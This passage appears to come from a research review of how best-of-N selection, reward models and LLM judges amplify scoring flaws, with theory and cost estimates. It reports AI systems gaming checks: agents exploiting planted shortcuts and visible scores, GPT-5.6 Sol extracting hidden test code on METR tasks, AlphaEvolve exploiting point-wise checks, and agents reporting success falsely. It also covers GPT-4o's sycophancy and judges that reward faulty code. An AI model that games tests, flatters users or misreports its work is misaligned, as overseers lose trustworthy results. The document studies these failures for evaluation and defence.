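where the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates, and if their spread is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. The formula ignores how often the model is right, so it is only a rough guide. It does show that even a small N can be too large for a bad enough reward model.

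A provider usually can't tell which candidates are right, so Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores alone, treat the higher curve as the scores of the right answers, and stop sampling early if the formula predicts a decline. This method needs no graded answers, but it would mislead a provider on questions where the reward model scores a common mistake above the right answer.

### Tuning N and softening the choice

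A provider that can measure true quality on a sample of answers can look for the best N. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. A provider that finds a peak therefore doesn't need to search for a higher one at larger N. Their program, HedgeTune, calculates where the peak is from answers that have both proxy and true scores. The provider needs the true scores only once, for calibration, so a stronger, more expensive judge can supply them, but the result is then only as accurate as that judge's scores.

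Another option is soft best-of-N, which favors high-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one. It chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method behaves like ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one text. Their proxy was accurate except among its top scorers, where they made higher scores mean lower quality. When this fault affected only the top 5% and there were about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in the faulty 5%, compared with 19% for four.

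They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning N or λ kept it at the peak. For the proxies that were wrong from the start, the best policy was to deliver a single sample.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how much quality best-of-N can lose in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that its shortfall from a good target is at most

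A/N + ε√N,

where A reflects how hard good answers are to find and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The A/N term shrinks as the provider draws more candidates, because a good one is more likely to be among them. The ε√N term grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, including one that the reward model badly overrates. If one answer in 1,000 has such an error, the best of 16 will be one of those answers 1.6% of the time, and the best of 1,024 will be one 64% of the time. The researchers also prove that on some problems the loss really does grow with √N.

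The best N balances the two terms. If the typical error falls by a factor of eight, the provider can use about four times as many candidates. But even with the best N, best-of-N does worse than the best possible method on some problems.

Huang and colleagues designed a method called InferenceTimePessimism to close that gap. It sets a minimum score and weights each answer above that minimum in proportion to the margin. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability based on its weight, and delivers the first one it accepts. A setting, β (unrelated to the β in Gao's curve), controls how cautious the method is. For a given β, no answer can become more than a fixed number of times as likely to be delivered as it would be from a single sample, however high its score and however many candidates the provider draws.

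The table shows how likely each of the shopkeeper's letters is to be delivered under three rules. Soft selection uses λ = 2, and pessimistic selection uses its ideal form with β = 0.5.

| Letter | Score | True quality | Best-of-four | Soft selection | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Third | 2.1 | 1.6 | 100% | 54% | 52% |
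| Fourth | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0% | 36% | 42% |

Both alternatives often pick the fourth letter, which is actually the best. The letters they pick have an average quality of 1.64 and 1.67, compared with 1.60 for best-of-four. If the scores were more accurate, both would do worse than best-of-four, because they would sometimes reject the top-scoring letter when it was the best.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N on mathematics and science questions. The figures below show the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample when the small open model Phi-3-Mini wrote up to 8,192 answers per school mathematics question.

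| Reward model | Weights | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, selecting the best of 8,192 answers gave a worse result than drawing one, and a pessimistic selection rule prevented the loss. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did at least as well as the pessimistic rule, even with that many candidates. Replacing the reward model made far more difference than changing the selection rule.

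The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for their method but didn't look for the best N for the other method. Many of the differences in their tests were not statistically significant. Their theory predicts little advantage for pessimism when answers are simply right or wrong, so pessimism may help more with work where quality varies by degrees.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics rises and then falls as N grows, and presents another pessimistic rule whose accuracy keeps improving. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question judging best-of-N by average true reward, the measure used in the earlier pessimism paper, which Block also worked on. They instead measure how often one method's answer beats another's, which is closer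 to how developers train and test reward models. By that standard, the earlier remedies are no longer the best possible. Ordinary best-of-N can still exploit a reward model's faults, but Sriraman and Block describe a simple variant that provably avoids this and performs as well as any method can.

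## What a shift in spending would do to Goodhart exposure

A cautious selection rule limits how far a flawed score can distort one answer. How much more exposed users would be if providers spent more on sampling depends on four factors: the fraction of delivered answers that a score has picked, the selection pressure on those answers, the verifier's exploitable error, and the stakes. Exploitable error means mistakes that let a bad answer score as well as a good one, or better. As a rough formula, the added loss is

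answers delivered × fraction selected × added chance of an overrated bad answer × cost of one.

The third term depends on both pressure and exploitable error. A badly flawed reward model does no harm at delivery if nobody uses it to choose among answers. Even heavy selection does little harm if the language model never writes answers that the reward model overrates.

### Why compute share is a poor guide

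The table compares three services that handle equal-sized requests. It excludes the cost of scoring. The last column gives the average KL divergence over all requests, including those that get a single sample.

| Service | Compute discarded | Answers selected | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 on every request | 50% | 100% | 0.19 nats |
| Best of 100 on 1% of requests | 50% | 1% | 0.04 nats |
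| Best of 1,000 on 1% of requests | 91% | 1% | 0.06 nats |

The first two services discard the same share of compute, but the first applies about five times as much average pressure to its answers. The third service discards nearly everything it generates, yet its average pressure is less than a third of the first's.

KL divergence can hide rare faults, though. As shown earlier, a large N can make even a rare overrated answer likely to be chosen, so a provider also needs to know how often the worst errors in scoring occur.

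A reward model's average accuracy doesn't fully measure Goodhart exposure, because best-of-N mostly uses the top of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues point out in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that the best of 64 answers comes from the top-scoring 1% about half the time, compared with 4% of the time for the best of four. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average. All six involved writing Python programs. For three of those reward models, including one with 340 billion weights, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than picking one at random.

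Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the researchers' measure of the top scores. Both measures require knowing which answers are right, which is easy to check for short programs and hard for advice.

### Best-of-four in consumer chat

Suppose a chat provider generates four replies to every message and uses a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices, to pick one. Every answer users see is then selected by its score, but the optimization pressure is low, at 0.64 nats.

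Flattery is the best-documented fault such a model might reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then tested which ones predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found more emotional validation in the answers people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found preferred answers somewhat more validating, though ties were common and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

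Suppose one reply in ten flatters the user harmfully, and the preference model ranks such a reply above an otherwise equal honest one 56% of the time. If we extend the preference formula given earlier to four replies, selecting one of them raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 11.7%. If the preference model instead ranked the flattering reply higher only 44% of the time, the share would fall to 8.5%.

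Any one user would find it hard to notice an increase of 1.7 percentage points, but across a billion replies a day it would mean 17 million more flattering replies.

### Tests in coding agents

The exploitable error in a test suite is the set of wrong programs that pass it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that, in a benchmark of real software faults, some tests never run the code that the repair affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. The researchers wrote stronger tests, which, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had passed before (about 20%). Some of those repairs may have been valid, since the researchers had to revise or remove faulty new tests in 53 of 500 tasks.

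Suppose the 20% figure is accurate, and that half of an agent's attempts are right, 12.5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 37.5% fail them. A customer who runs the agent four times and takes any repair that passes gets a correct one 78% of the time, up from 50% with a single attempt. The share of customers with a hidden fault also rises, from 12.5% to just under 20%, because the tests screen out most of the visible failures.

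With more attempts, the share of hidden faults levels off at 20%, much as with the accept-or-reject verifier described earlier. Even with unlimited attempts, the pressure, measured by KL divergence, can't exceed −log(0.625), or 0.47 nats, where 0.625 is the chance that an attempt passes. On a task where only 5% of attempts pass, the limit is 3 nats, and more of the passing attempts may be wrong.

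### Judges in open-ended agent work

Much agent work, such as reviewing a contract or researching a market, has no test suite, so a language model would compare several versions of the result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) examined agents doing tasks in business-management software. The software returned error messages for malformed requests but no warnings about poor business decisions, and the agents almost always reported success.

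A judge can also reward faults. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that gave four out of five to code that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges comparing agents' work may favour the longer record whether or not the extra steps help, and may overlook calls to tools that don't exist. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested six judging methods on 931 recorded tasks and found that none was best throughout.

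The next table uses the same mix of attempts as the coding example. The last column shows a case close to the worst, where the judge always ranks the convincing wrong answers first, then the right ones, then the visibly wrong ones.

| Attempts | Tests: right / hidden fault | Judge: right / hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 12.5% | 50% / 12.5% |
| 4 | 78% / 20% | 57% / 41% |
| 16 | 80% / 20% | 12% / 88% |

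With four attempts, customers still get slightly more right answers than with one, so a provider that measured only average quality might be satisfied with the judge. With 16, using the judge does more harm than good. A judge that overlooked the hidden faults but didn't favour them would do no worse than the tests.

To compare the three cases in dollars, suppose agents do ten million coding jobs and ten million open-ended jobs a day, and use best-of-four sampling on a fifth of each. Suppose also that a hidden fault costs $10 and a harmfully flattering chat reply costs one cent.

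| Case | Added bad answers a day | Added loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, all replies | 17 million | $0.17 million |
| Coding, with tests | 142,000 | $1.4 million |
| Open-ended work, with a judge | 578,000 | $5.8 million |

The losses leave out the benefits, which are large for coding, where the extra attempts also produce about 570,000 more right repairs a day.

Judge-based selection raises exposure most here because the judge favours faults that are expensive and common enough to turn up in a few attempts. Exposure would rise as much in chat if a harmful reply cost 34 cents on average. That could happen if one such reply in 3,000 did $1,000 of damage, for instance by encouraging someone to stop taking medicine. But selection seems least likely to spread in chat, because it costs more and makes users wait, and most of the extra sampling expected in coding can use tests instead of a judge.

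### Revising towards a score

The attempts discussed so far have been independent. An agent that sees a score, changes its work and tries again can exploit the score's faults much more than independent attempts can.

Suppose an answer gets an undeserved top mark only if it has four particular features, and each turns up by chance in one attempt out of ten. An independent attempt has all four about once in 10,000 attempts. If the score rises a little with each feature, an agent can look for one feature at a time and keep each one it finds. That takes about ten attempts per feature, or 40 in all. This can happen without any intention to cheat if the agent keeps changes that raise the score.

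In an early experiment of this kind, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one language model, the writer, edit essays using scores from a second model, the judge. The judge's scores were close to people's for the original essays but much higher for the edited ones, which had got worse. The effect was stronger when the writer and the judge could see the same conversation, and weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

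Newer agents also exploit scores they can see. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them data-analysis tasks in which they could repeatedly edit a program and check its score until time ran out. In one task, the records came from devices that each had its own fixed error. A program that looked up each device's past values scored better on the visible test than an honest program that learned the general pattern in the data, but it failed on new devices.

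Across all tasks, the agents' final programs exploited a planted shortcut in 57% of runs. The rate was 82.5% in the device task and 16% in a task with no real pattern to find. Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%.

These tasks contained deliberate shortcuts, and the researchers didn't compare repeated revision with single attempts, so the 57% doesn't measure how much the visible score added. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that agents often start exploiting faults only after several games in the same conversation.

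Mathematicians have seen the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it exploiting checks that tested a condition only at individual points, even though it had to hold everywhere.

A developer can create similar pressure without selecting any individual answer. One of Wahi's systems repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to score better with a judge. The pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80% because the new instructions made the agent fill every explanation with keywords the judge rewarded. The agent did not get better at finding faults in contracts.

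Feedback doesn't always make code worse. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, told coding agents when a function they had changed was too complicated. The agents wrote simpler code that did as well as before on tests they hadn't seen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared three kinds of retry: with no information, with the previous repair, and with the previous repair plus a list of failed tests. Success rates didn't differ significantly, but the experiment was probably too small to detect a real difference. At most 2.9% of the later rounds made the code worse.

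### GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on METR's usual software tasks. The estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
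| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks a task's rules to score better. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

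METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, since those tasks take a skilled person at most about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

This was an evaluation, and customers' jobs may give a model fewer chances to cheat, or different ones. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect the cheating rate. But METR had people looking for cheating, whereas a company that automatically accepted whatever passed its tests would have counted any cheating the tests missed as success. If it ran several attempts, it might have picked the one that cheated.

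### Flattery without selection

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how much damage training alone can do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

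The results of OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began a full rollback on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

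The company blames changes in training and doesn't mention choosing among several replies. In the four-factor account, the fraction of replies selected at delivery could have been zero, and hundreds of millions of people were still exposed to a faulty score. Spending on selection is therefore a poor measure of total Goodhart damage, even if it accurately measures the part that selection adds.

Ratings may not be the only source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models at successive stages of training. Much of the flattery appeared before training on people's preferences began, and that training often added little. If flattering replies are common among the candidates, a scorer that detects them could help by rejecting them.

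Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this. They used the preference model from Claude 2's training to choose among up to 32 answers from an older Claude model. This reduced two kinds of flattery, including mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake. But mimicry increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with the same preference model. The same score can evidently have opposite effects in selection and training, though the comparison doesn't show that selection is safer, because the starting models and prompts differed.

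The scorer's quality made a large difference. In another of their tests, a model told to flatter wrote 4,096 replies to each of a set of common misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model still chose a flattering reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect scorer.

Separate safety filters can also help, but they don't correct for a faulty reward model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows how selection can favour the unsafe answers a filter misses. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe and the reward model scores them highest, the answer selected from four is unsafe 3.9% of the time.

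### Using one score for both training and selection

A provider that has already trained a reward model will be tempted to use it again at delivery. Training and delivery would then both favor answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose distillation has taught a model to write answers like the best of 16 from its original version. If the provider now draws four answers from the distilled model and picks the best by the same score, users get the equivalent of the best of 64 original answers. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 1.8 to 3.2 nats. A team that measured only the new step would record 0.64 nats.

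Suppose also that one original answer in 1,000 has a fault that always earns it the top score. After training, 1.6% of single samples have the fault. Selecting among those samples by the same score raises the share to 6.2% of delivered answers.

An independent verifier that could detect the fault would almost eliminate it, because all four candidates would rarely have it at once. If the verifier couldn't detect the fault but didn't favour it either, the rate would stay at 1.6%. Either verifier would give the provider a better result than reusing the original score. This calculation assumes perfect distillation, and Sharma and colleagues tested selection and training separately, so their results don't show how the effects combine in a real system.

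*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason to use different scores for training and for best-of-N selection. It proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best possible choice for best-of-N. The same model can still be worse for training than a less accurate one.

### How independent is a second verifier?

Different judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as

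n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5, and adding more with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrives at between 2.0 and 2.4 for a panel of nine.

A model is especially bad at catching its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

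*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that as models get stronger, they become less useful for checking themselves and more useful for checking models from other families. That favours buying the second check from a different supplier, as the tests of repeated checks described earlier also suggested. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, so this advantage may shrink as models improve. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised grading models tended to be wrong in the same places.

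Ordinary code is more independent because it doesn't share a language model's biases. In Wahi's later system, simple programs check every proposed change, and a judge can't overrule a rejection. Wahi also plants a test case that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Over about fifty rounds, the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. But Wahi has no mechanical remedy for three of the eleven kinds of failure in the study. One is misjudging severity, as when a judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.
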